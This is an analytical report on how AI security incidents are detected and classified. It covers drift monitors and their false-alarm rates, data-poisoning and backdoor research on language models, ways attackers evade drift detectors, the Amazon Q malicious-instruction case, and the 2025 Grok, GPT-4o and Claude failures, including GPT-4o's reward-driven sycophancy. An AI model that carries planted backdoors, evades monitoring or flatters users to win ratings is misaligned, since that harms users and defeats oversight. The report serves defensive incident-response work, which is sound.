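Most alarms will be false if attacks are rare, even when the monitor is fairly good. As an invented example, suppose an organisation monitors 20 models for 50 weeks each, giving 1,000 model-weeks. Attackers poison the data in two of those model-weeks. The monitor raises an alarm in 50% of the poisoned model-weeks and 5% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
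|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned weeks | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other weeks | about 50 | about 948 | 998 |
| All weeks | about 51 | about 949 | 1,000 |

Only about one alarm in 51 comes from an attack. The alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of poisoning from 0.2% to about 2%. But a team that opened a security incident for every alarm would open 50 false incidents to find one attack, and it would still miss the other one.

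Reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. If the monitor caught both attacks and still raised an alarm in 5% of other weeks, about one alarm in 26 would be real. If it still caught only one attack but raised false alarms in 1% of other weeks, about one in 11 would be real.

The result also depends on how common attacks are, which few operators know. If attackers poisoned 20 of the 1,000 weeks, about one in six of the original monitor's alarms would indicate a real attack. A bank should therefore take the same alarm more seriously if criminals have already abused its feedback channel. Its analysts can only make that adjustment if its records list earlier cases as attacks rather than maintenance.

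### Can a better detector separate malicious from natural drift?

Korycki and Krawczyk argued in 2020 that existing drift detectors could not tell an attack from ordinary change, because they measure how different the new data are without analysing their content. They described two ways of poisoning a data stream. An attacker can scatter individual corrupted records through it, which may slow the model's adaptation to real change without raising a false alarm. Or the attacker can inject a group of records that form a consistent false pattern, which a detector may mistake for a real trend.

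Their own detector uses a small neural network that learns a compressed description of recent data and tries to reconstruct each new batch from it. A change in the trend of its reconstruction errors indicates drift. To resist poisoning, the training procedure reduces the influence of extreme records and switches off inputs that look corrupted.

The experiments used 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, with between 1 million and 9.6 million records each. In one set of tests, Korycki and Krawczyk randomly changed the labels of 5% to 25% of the records. In another, they inserted between 10 and 100 false patterns of 250 records each. They compared their detector with five established ones, pairing each with the same type of classifier. Their detector ranked first on their robustness score for all 12 streams in both sets of tests. The formula for this score measures a loss, so low values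 should be good, but the tables rank high values first. This makes the rankings easier to rely on than the individual scores.

Korycki and Krawczyk measured how well the classifier coped, not how often the detector correctly identified an attack, so their results do not provide the two percentages needed for a base-rate calculation. The random label changes are also a poor imitation of an attacker. The paper distinguishes malicious poisoning from unintentional noise, but randomly changed labels look just like careless annotators' mistakes. The bank's fraudsters would change only the labels that help them. The experimenters also fixed the attacks in advance, so the simulated attackers did not adapt to the detector.

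More recently, *USAD* (2026) reported error rates for a different problem, comparing harmless and malicious changes in images. The harmless change was a switch from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, to a newer collection of similar ones. The malicious change was a standard attack that alters the original photographs very slightly to make a model misclassify them. The two proposed statistics wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the harmless batches and detected every batch of altered images. With a stricter threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless batches, they still detected almost all the attacks.

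These are good results, but when attacks are rare, most alarms would still be false. With two attacks in 1,000 batches, perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 10%, about one alarm in 51 would be real, the same as for the much weaker monitor in the invented example. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about one in six would be real. The comparison also covers only altered inputs to a finished model, not corrupted training labels. It includes only one kind of harmless change, a new set of similar photographs, which is milder than the change a bank would see during a holiday season.

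Attackers can also try to avoid the drift detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested attacks on a malware classifier and its drift detector together in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026). In their scenario, human analysts inspect the 500 files that have drifted furthest from the training data. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels a malicious file harmless and the file stays out of those 500.

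The simulated attackers knew 10% of the training data and built copies of the defender's models. In some tests they designed their changes against a copy of the classifier, and in others against the type of neural network that some drift detectors use. They therefore partly adapted to the detector, but never optimised a change against both models at once.

Larger changes to the malicious files made the classifier alone easier to fool. On one of the two datasets, the success rate rose from 78% with the smallest changes to 100% with the largest. But against the classifier and one of the detectors together, very large changes could lower the success rate, because the files no longer resembled anything in the training data. Adding more poisoned files to the training set could also lower it. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to keep the attack small, and a small attack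 is the least likely to set off a drift alarm.

The limit of 500 files creates another difficulty. One test month contained 6,212 files, so analysts could inspect about 8% of them. In a month with a lot of natural drift, ordinary files would take up more of the 500 places, and a malicious file could look stranger than in a quieter month and still go uninspected. Yang and colleagues did not test this directly, but it follows from how they select files. For the bank, attacks would be harder to catch during the holiday season.

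Drift statistics can also help assess how well an attack is hidden. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) uses PSI, the KS statistic and a related measure to compare a classifier's scores for original and modified malware. A low value means the modified files don't stand out. An attacker who knows which index a bank uses could run the same comparison before sending anything.

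The problem takes another form in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains the model on its own records and sends the updates to a central server, which combines them. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of the field, explains that a malicious participant can affect the shared model by training on poisoned records. It also cites evidence that combining the updates can dilute the effect of false labels.

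Dilution reduces the harm from an attack, but it may also make the attack harder to notice in the shared model's performance. The server can look for unusual updates instead, but honest participants also differ. A bank for students and a bank for pensioners would send different updates because their customers spend differently. The evidence on dilution doesn't show how often a server mistakes an unusual bank for a malicious one. To measure that, researchers would need a test that includes both.

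### Which evidence can settle the cause?

Current response guidance leaves the final judgement to people. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists poisoning, deliberate manipulation of concept drift and changes in the environment as possible causes of significant drift. Its sample playbook for poisoned training data starts with an automatic scan for distribution shifts and unusual labels. An analyst then reviews the anomaly scores and decides how likely poisoning is.

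The bank has less than a week before its next retraining. The times in the table are estimates for this invented case, in which the bank keeps good records and has a fairly small fraud model.

| Check | Time needed | Finding that would support poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the current model with a frozen copy | A few hours | The older model still flags about 2.0% of this week's payments |
| Trace the source of the training labels | Hours to two days | A small group of linked accounts supplied many of the new labels |
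| Examine access and change logs | Hours to several days | The accounts share devices or addresses, or somebody altered the labels directly |
| Retrain without the suspect labels | One or two days | The flagged share returns to about 2.0% |
| Confirm a sample of payments independently | Days to weeks | Payments with "legitimate" labels prove to be fraudulent |

A frozen copy is an earlier version of the model that the bank saved and no longer updates. The bank can run the frozen copy and the current model on the same 100,000 payments. If the frozen copy flags 2,000 and the current model flags 1,200, retraining has changed the model's decisions. If both flag about 1,200, the cause is probably in the payments or the data feed. A jump in the number of payments then suggests holiday spending, while a sudden run of amounts that are empty or a hundred times too large suggests a broken feed.

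This comparison is quick, but the models may differ because the current one has learned something true about the season's purchases, not because of an attack. They may also agree during an attack if the fraudsters began before the bank saved the frozen copy. Solozobov considers disagreement between models the strongest kind of indicator, in theory, for changes caused by an adversary, but did not test this and warns that the indicator fails when the same problem affects every model. The bank would do better to keep several older versions than only last week's.

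Tracing the labels can help investigators identify who supplied them. CoSAI recommends that operators track which user inputs enter the training data and what effect they have. If every label has an account number and a date, an analyst can list the labels added since the frozen copy and look for groups among them. If the bank stored only the final training file, this evidence may not exist.

A suspicious group of linked accounts can make an alarm much more likely to be an attack. In the invented example, one of the 51 alarms is a real attack. If linked accounts turn up in 80% of poisoned weeks and 2% of other weeks, they would appear in about one of the 50 false alarms and have an 80% chance of appearing in the real one. An alarm with linked accounts would then have about a 44% probability of being an attack, up from 2%. This assumes that linked accounts are no more common among false alarms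 than in other harmless weeks. A holiday promotion that brings in many new customers at once could break that assumption.

Access logs are most useful when somebody entered a system without permission. In the bank case they may show no unauthorized entry, because the fraudsters used their own accounts and the proper feedback form, but they can still connect accounts that seemed unrelated. Change logs may also show that the cause was ordinary. If an engineer updated the data feed at 9:40 and the flagged share fell at 9:45, the security team can probably hand the case over quickly.

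Retraining without the suspect labels tests whether they caused the change. The engineers train one model on all the data and another without the labels from the linked accounts. They should also train a third after removing an equal number of labels at random, because removing even accurate data can change a model. If the flagged share recovers only when the suspect labels are missing, those labels are very probably responsible. The test doesn't show intent, because honest customers who misunderstood the question could have had the same effect.

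A bank that retrains its fraud model every week can afford to train it three times for this test, but Musser and colleagues note that retraining an AI model to repair a weakness can be very expensive or infeasible. The operator of a large model might have to settle for the evidence from labels and logs.

Independent confirmation is the slowest check in the table, and the only one that shows directly whether the labels are false. The bank can't rely on asking the account holders again, because fraudsters would give the same answer. It needs reports from merchants, other banks or customers who lost money. Checking a sample is faster. If investigators independently check 100 randomly chosen payments out of the 800 that lost their flags and find no fraud, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the 800 are fraudulent. That would make a large poisoning attack unlikely, but a small,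 careful one would still be possible.

The checks also have to start before anyone cleans up. CoSAI advises responders to make forensic copies, including the model's weights, before they contain an incident. This matters especially at the bank, where each weekly retraining may overwrite the previous model.

The bank can act before it knows whether the drift is an attack. It can leave unconfirmed labels from the linked accounts out of the next retraining and use the rest, so that the model still learns about the season's purchases and the suspect labels do no further damage. If the current model is letting too much fraud through, restoring an approved earlier version may be faster than deploying a new one because, as Solozobov notes, regulated financial firms must validate their software before using it.

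A difference between the current and frozen models is not enough to move a case out of "undetermined" in the European taxonomy. Confirmed false labels from a group of linked accounts would justify "unauthorised modification of information", if false answers count as unauthorised. If the next retraining happens before the labels are confirmed false, the case should remain open as a suspected incident, with the saved models and labels attached.

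## How is poisoned training data classified when the harm appears later?

The bank retrains its model every week, so its staff can still find the false labels, the model trained on them and the payments it missed. Poisoning is often much slower. Somebody may plant text on a website in spring, an AI developer may train on a copy of it in autumn, and one of the developer's customers may see the first wrong answer a year later. Security teams then have to classify a single attack spread over several dates and organisations.

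### How poisoned data reaches a model

Large language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text using an enormous collection, much of it copied from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to turn the model into an assistant. An attacker could poison the data for either stage, but pretraining data is easier to reach because anyone can publish on the web, while post-training data usually comes from staff, contractors or users.

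Most planted text never reaches a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that comments posted under web pages would do so, using simulated comments to avoid harming live sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. Standard text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters that developers use to remove unsuitable text. Together, these figures give a chance of about 0.13% per page. The site's owner controls whether strangers can comment, whoever runs the crawler controls what it copies, and the AI developer controls the filters, so nobody controls the whole route.

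Poison that does get through can make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with a controlled share of corrupted data. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, and found that it roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are fitted numbers. Doubling the poisoned share would double the damage if a were 1 and quadruple it if a were 2. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length. Because this damage shows up on clean text, a developer has some chance of noticing it in ordinary tests.

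A backdoor is harder to notice because it makes a model misbehave only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the input. Suppose the fraudsters vouch only for payments with the reference "garden chairs 17". The model may learn to pass any payment with that reference and treat all others as before. The share of payments flagged would stay near 2.0%, so the drift alarm would not go off, and the bank might notice nothing until a customer's money went missing.

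### How many poisoned documents are enough?

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether poisoning with a fixed number of documents would work at any scale. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, challenged researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, even a small percentage is an impractical amount of text.

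They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of clean text per parameter, so larger models received more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions, and they trained three models for every combination of model size, amount of clean text and number of poisoned documents.

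Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team compared each model's output on 300 test passages with and without the trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents reliably created the backdoor, but 100 did not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of documents mattered far more than their share. The same was true in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

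Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish, which is easy to measure but does little damage, and did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the findings of Souly and colleagues do not prove that 250 documents could make a leading commercial model steal data. Anthropic points out that attackers' main obstacle is getting their documents into the training set. At the 0.13% rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

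Later studies disagree about whether backdoors last longer in larger models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data of models they then trained to operate a computer. The backdoor survived clean post-training and was stronger in larger models, across sizes from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In most tests, they poisoned 0.1% of the data, a far larger share than in the 2025 study. A single run with 2,500 poisoned documents had only a weak effect.

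Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they planted a preference for one company over another. After post-training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that one simple backdoor had a persistence rate of up to 91% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. These experiments used different poisons, training methods and measures, so they do not establish a general rule. An investigator should therefore not close a case just because the developer has since trained the same model on clean data.

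Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In an experiment from *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, it answered in German on 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael. The clean lists probably gave the model a contrast, so it connected German with the name rather than with the task of listing numbers.

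This result came from fine-tuning and needed both a trigger and a minimum number of poisoned examples. Still, an investigator who tests a suspicious dataset by itself could wrongly clear it. An incident record should therefore identify the other data in the training run and give the number of poisoned records and their share of the total.

### A compromised dependency fits the old categories

Not every attack that involves AI is hard to classify. *ATLAS* (2020), which MITRE still updates, includes a July 2025 case involving Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. On 13 July, somebody used an access token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The code was supposed to start an AI agent with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

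Amazon released the code in version 1.84.0 on 17 July and acknowledged the problem on 23 July. By 25 July, it had withdrawn that version and published a clean one. According to Amazon Web Services, a syntax error stopped the code from running, so it didn't affect any customers.

"Malicious code" in the European taxonomy describes this case well, even though the harmful part was a set of instructions to an AI agent. "Supply-chain compromise", meaning an attack through software or a supplier that the victim trusts, describes the route equally well. Responders could name the affected version and tell customers to replace it, without retraining a model. The change was clearly unauthorized because Amazon had not approved it, even though the token allowed it.

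Whether the case was an incident is more debatable. The US federal definition includes events that imminently jeopardise a system, so a released program with instructions to delete files could qualify. It probably would not be an AI security incident under the proposal by Bieringer and colleagues, which requires harm.

Conventional categories also fit malicious code in a model file if the code runs when someone loads the file. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* attributes such attacks to unsafe file formats and loading software. The remedy is to change the format or the software, as with any other unsafe file.

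### Which date should the record use?

MITRE dates the Amazon case to 13 July, the day of the malicious change. The choice makes little difference there, because Amazon acknowledged the problem ten days later. For a poisoned language model, it can decide which year's statistics include the incident, as in this invented example:

| Date | What happens | What this date is useful for |
|---|---|---|
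| 12 November 2025 | An attacker plants text on a public website | Counting when attackers were active |
| 3 February 2026 | A crawler copies the page into a public dataset | Finding affected copies of the dataset |
| 10 May 2026 | A developer trains a model on the dataset | Finding affected versions of the model |
| 20 January 2027 | A trigger causes the first harmful answer | Measuring how long the harm lasted |
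| 4 March 2027 | Investigators trace the answer to the planted text | Counting how many cases investigators found |

If a national security agency counts poisoning attacks by the date of tampering, it will have to revise its 2025 total when a 2025 attack is discovered in 2027. Counting by the date of discovery avoids these revisions, but an increase may only mean that investigators have become better at finding old attacks.

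It may also be impossible to tell when the tampering happened. A copy made on 3 February proves that the text was online by then, but not when somebody posted it. The date should then be recorded as "no later than 3 February", with the exact date left blank. ATLAS already marks whether a date is accurate to the day or only to the month, and adding a field for the earliest and latest possible dates would be a small change.

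The date of the training run is the most useful one for the developer. Models trained before 10 May did not learn from this copy of the text, but every later model built on the poisoned one needs checking. If a form has only one date field, the developer has to choose between this date and the date the attacker was active, so separate fields are worth the extra work.

### Who is the victim?

In this example, the attacker's text passes through a website, a public dataset, a developer's training run and a customer's service. The website still works, and its owner may consider the planted text mere spam. The dataset contains an accurate copy of the page, so its maintainer could reasonably say nobody has tampered with it. The developer's model has learned something its engineers didn't intend, and the customer may be the only one to lose money.

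The maintainer has a weaker argument if an attacker buys an expired domain and replaces the pictures there. The dataset's links then lead to different pictures from the ones the maintainer chose, so the dataset itself has lost integrity.

A case involving VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files and security companies share the results, shows how a record can name the wrong victim. According to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS entry, researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many of the samples had arrived through a sharing platform within a short time. AVID (2023), the AI Vulnerability Database, adds that all the samples had the same compile time. Someone had turned one original file into many variants with a tool that rewrites a program's code. Some variants could not run but were still classified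 as the same ransomware.

AVID lists VirusTotal as the deployer and leaves the developer field empty. But VirusTotal worked as intended when it accepted and shared suspicious files. Any lasting harm would be to other companies' malware detectors that learned from the variants. AVID's entry therefore shows where the data came in but not whose model it may have damaged. Separate fields for the entry point and each affected model would help, with "unknown" entered wherever nobody has checked.

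### Is a poisoned dataset a vulnerability or an incident?

AVID classifies the VirusTotal case as a vulnerability, in the subcategory "Ingest Poisoning" at the data preparation stage. PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS classifies it as an incident. Both labels are defensible, because learning from a flood of near-identical files is a weakness in the process, and sending such a flood is an event. Bieringer and colleagues recommend separate but linked records, which would capture both the weakness and the event.

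The same dataset can also have a different status for each organisation. If a dataset links to an expired domain that is still for sale, it has a vulnerability. Once an attacker buys the domain and replaces the pictures hosted there, the dataset's maintainer has an incident. A developer who has not yet downloaded the pictures has only a warning, while one who has trained a model on them has a suspected incident. If the definition of an incident requires harm, the second developer's case remains a vulnerability until the model's behaviour harms somebody.

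If ten developers train on the same poisoned dataset, a national total could show one attack or ten incidents. Both figures are useful, so the ten records should share a reference to the original tampering. Otherwise, a reader could assume that ten separate attackers were responsible.

### Can permitted data be an unauthorised modification?

The fraudsters' lies can count as an unauthorised insertion because the bank had asked for truthful answers. This reasoning is less convincing for VirusTotal, which invites people to upload suspicious files, including altered ransomware. The uploader is unknown, and might have been an attacker trying to confuse malware detectors or somebody testing a new tool. "Suspected poisoning" is a better label than "unauthorised modification" unless further evidence shows what the uploader intended.

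The same classification question applies to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from conversations and released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, and it soon began to post similar ones. Microsoft took it offline within a day, apologised, and blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability in the chatbot.

The users did not have to break into an account to do this. Microsoft had invited the public to talk to Tay and, unlike the bank, had not asked for true statements. The users may have broken Twitter's rules on abuse, but those were not Microsoft's security policies. "Unauthorised modification" is therefore a doubtful label, although a coordinated attempt to change a chatbot's behaviour is clearly hostile.

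It's also unclear how much of the abuse Tay had learned. Reporters found at the time that it would repeat a sentence if a user asked it to. The repeated posts were harmful, but they aren't evidence of poisoning, because a program can repeat a sentence without learning from it. An analyst would need Tay's internal records to separate the repeated posts from the learned ones.

Web comments are even harder to classify because, although a site's owner may invite readers to comment, the AI developer who later copies the page has no agreement with those readers. Posting thousands of automated comments may well violate the site's terms of use, but that doesn't settle whether anyone had authority to influence the developer's model. A scheme could handle all these cases by recording damage to accuracy in one field and evidence of hostile intent in another. It would not have to call contributors "unauthorised"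 when nobody had told them what they were allowed to submit.

### Do CVE and CWE cover poisoned models?

Security teams track vulnerabilities with two public systems. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each flaw in a product an identifier, while the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes the types of mistake that lead to them. The flaw in the Amazon extension is listed as CVE-2025-8217, so every customer and supplier can refer to the same problem.

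A poisoned model is a poor fit for CVE. NVIDIA, which publishes AI models itself, argues that a CVE identifier should mark a separate, fixable weakness and is useful only if the problem is specific to one model. Most attacks on models don't qualify because they work against almost any model that people can query freely. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for deliberate poisoning that puts a reproducible backdoor into a particular model weights file, though it thinks supply-chain checks are often a better solution.

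The exception is sensible for a file that thousands of people have downloaded, because they could use an identifier to find the file they need to delete. It is less useful for a model that customers can reach only over the internet, since they can't inspect or replace it. A software company can often make a repair by correcting a few lines of code, but the developer of a poisoned model may have to find the bad data and train the model again. If other people have built models on the poisoned one, each of those would need a separate test.

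Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also places poisoning outside CVE's scope, but concludes that the system for sharing vulnerability information should expand to include it. The company has an interest in wider coverage because it sells security products, just as a model publisher has an interest in narrower coverage.

The CVE Program has not settled this question. According to security company Zafran, a CVE working group formed in August 2024 is developing guidance on which aspects of AI systems should qualify for CVE records. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) sorted records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI. Maugeri considers it unclear whether the program is ready to capture AI-related vulnerabilities adequately.

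Some of the CVE Program's recent work on AI concerns the use of AI tools to find vulnerabilities. At its forum on 30 July, participants discussed how these tools are increasing the number of reports that people have to check (CVE Program, 2026). In its advice for researchers who use language models to find vulnerabilities, the programme recommends an identifier for every public disclosure that meets its criteria, however minor the flaw. This will produce more CVE records, but it does not provide a rule for poisoned models.

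CWE has added entries for generative AI. CWE-1426 covers software that fails to check a model's output properly, and CWE-1427 covers prompts that do not keep outside input separate from the developer's instructions. Both describe mistakes in the application around a model, not a model that has learned from poisoned data.

An older entry, CWE-345 (insufficient verification of data authenticity), fits the bank better because its feedback form accepts every answer unchecked. The bank could use CWE-345 for the form, but it does not need a CVE identifier for the poisoned model because nobody outside the bank runs a copy. Listing the affected model versions in its own incident record would be more useful.

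## When is an anomalous output a security incident?

An anomalous output can be a security incident because of what it contains or because of what caused it. If a bank's customer-service chatbot gives somebody another customer's address, the reply breaches confidentiality whatever the cause. Bad advice about a loan is a security incident only if somebody attacked the chatbot, changed it without permission or broke a security policy, and the text of the reply rarely shows whether that happened.

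### Why one bad answer is weak evidence

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities it has calculated, so its answers vary. An investigator who repeats a question may never see the reported answer again. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes this as an obstacle to forensic work in its account of a May 2026 NIST workshop.

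Suppose the chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1% of the customers who ask a certain question. There is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that 100 repeats of the question would produce no harmful answer. An investigator needs about 300 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. After a repair, 300 good answers in a row would let the bank be about 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than 1% of replies. With 50,000 such questions a month, that could still mean almost 500 harmful answers. The calculation assumes that the investigator is testing the same system the customer complained about, with no changes to the model, its instructions or the documents it uses.

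A harmful answer may also leave no trace in the logs that security teams normally read. The network log shows that a customer's browser exchanged a few kilobytes with the bank's website, and the server log shows a program running normally. Both logs would look the same if the chatbot had explained an overdraft correctly. ExecutiveGov reports that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour.

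Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a guide for organisations that already have a response process, recommends that operators monitor a model's outputs and watch for unusual patterns, sudden rises in user complaints and shifts in the confidence of the classifiers that screen those outputs. A gap in one of those classifiers can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first. The full conversation is often the best evidence, but privacy settings may prevent the operator from keeping it. Microsoft advises organisations to resolve that conflict before an incident, and concedes that both sides will have to compromise.

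The seriousness of an output depends on who receives it. Microsoft compares inaccurate medical guidance with inaccurate trivia, noting that the same fault in the same model may cause both. Many security teams rate a data breach partly by the number of records exposed. By that measure, a chatbot that tells a patient to take ten times the right dose would score zero because it exposed no records. Microsoft therefore wants severity ratings to also reflect the subject, the people affected and the nature of the content.

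### Do generic categories lose information?

Microsoft argues that triage, the first sorting of incidents by type and urgency, "loses signal when incidents default to generic buckets". If a bank files every bad chatbot reply under "application error", a reply that gives the wrong branch opening time gets the same label as one that tells a customer to move her savings to a fraudster's account, and the person reviewing the queue can't tell from the label which to open first.

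The guide proposes four additional categories: content safety violations, model manipulation, exposure of training data, and misuse through natural language. Some describe an output and others a cause. If someone tampers with a chatbot and it then posts racist messages, the incident is both a content safety violation and model manipulation, but an analyst who sees only the messages can justify only the first category.

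Microsoft gives no incident data for its claim about triage, and it sells several of the products that the guide recommends. The claim is still plausible, because a label that covers everything can't help anyone set priorities. Microsoft also acknowledges that a larger taxonomy makes triage more complex and, without enough training, "creates confusion rather than clarity".

### Three failures of 2025

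Three companies published explanations after their chatbots behaved strangely in 2025. In each case users noticed something wrong with the answers, but the causes had little in common.

On 14 May, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that somebody had bypassed its review process for prompts and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each user's message, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

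This is the easiest of the three to classify. It fits well under "Unauthorised modification of information" in the European taxonomy, and a VERIS record would show an internal actor, misuse of legitimate access, and a loss of integrity. However, the classification depends on xAI's account. The company did not name the person responsible, and outsiders cannot check whether anyone with authority had approved the change.

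On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users found that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

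OpenAI published a fuller explanation on 2 May. It had combined several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the reward that limited flattery. The model had done well in the usual pre-release tests and in a trial with a small group of users, though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

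None of the conventional categories fits, because OpenAI intended the change and had the authority to make it. The bank's fraudsters also influenced a model through feedback, but they lied about their payments. OpenAI did not report any false ratings. People who prefer agreeable answers and rate them highly give accurate feedback that can still train a model to flatter. A coordinated group of dishonest raters might have produced the same behaviour, and that would have been data poisoning.

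Anthropic took longer to find out why, in August and early September, some users of its Claude models received poorer answers than usual, Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English replies, or computer code with obvious errors. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes these problems to three separate infrastructure bugs. One, which began on 5 August, sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, but 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic.

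Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month and corrected the routing on 4 September. The company's tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, which is the conflict Microsoft describes. One of the other bugs appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on.

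| Case | What users saw | Time to an explanation or repair | Cause, according to the company | Closest conventional category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May | Political claims in unrelated replies | Less than two days to an explanation | Unauthorised change to the prompt | Unauthorised modification |
| GPT-4o, April | Flattery and support for bad decisions | About five days to the full rollback, eight to the fuller explanation | The company's own training changes | None |
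| Claude, August and September | Poor answers, stray characters, faulty code | About a month to the repair of the first bug | Three infrastructure bugs | Software or configuration error |

Change records probably explain much of the difference in speed. A company can compare a prompt with its last approved version in minutes, and OpenAI knew when it had released its update. Anthropic had three overlapping faults, each with different symptoms on different hardware, so no single change matched all the complaints.

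The Claude case fits the European taxonomy as poorly as the bank's broken data feed, because the service kept running while some of its answers were wrong. An analyst could again use only the broad class of information content security. The case does not fit Microsoft's four categories either, because stray Thai characters are not a content safety violation, and nobody manipulated the model, exposed its training data or misused it. The analyst would probably fall back on a generic category.

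The security label is also a poor guide to harm. Grok's case is the clearest security incident, but the GPT-4o update may have affected more people, since OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time. Other definitions would change which cases count. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used one in an exercise with more than 50 experts. As quoted by SecurityWeek, it covers threats to an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability that disrupt the system's behaviour enough to require intervention, and it does not mention authority. The Claude bugs would qualify if integrity includes accurate answers. Whether the GPT-4o update would qualify is less certain, because it is hard to tell how much of the flattery was inaccurate rather than merely unwelcome.

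An operator can limit the damage before settling any of this. Microsoft recommends that teams have at least one containment measure, such as blocking certain inputs, that they can carry out within an hour of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the cause. OpenAI took such a measure when it changed the standing instructions on Sunday night, although this was three days after the release began.

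### Attack, misuse or malfunction

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) separates cyberattacks that target AI systems from harm caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST is considering separate guidance for each, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, divides AI incidents by intention instead. Its slides list data poisoning and backdoors as intentional, and data drift and user error as unintentional.

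The two divisions classify poisoning and drift the same way but differ on jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give answers its developer has forbidden, for example by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as a scene in a novel. In-Q-Tel's division would group jailbreaks with data poisoning because the user acts on purpose. NIST's would group them with malfunction if they count as misuse of a working system.

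Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the attacker hides the instructions in material the model is only supposed to read, such as an email or a web page, and the user may not know they are there. An anomalous output can also occur without an attacker. For example, the software that fetches the bank's records may confuse two customers who have the same name.

The table applies these causes to two replies from the bank's chatbot.

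| Cause | The reply contains another customer's address | The reply contains dangerous instructions but no private data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Attack, with a loss of confidentiality | Attack, because somebody has redirected the chatbot without authority |
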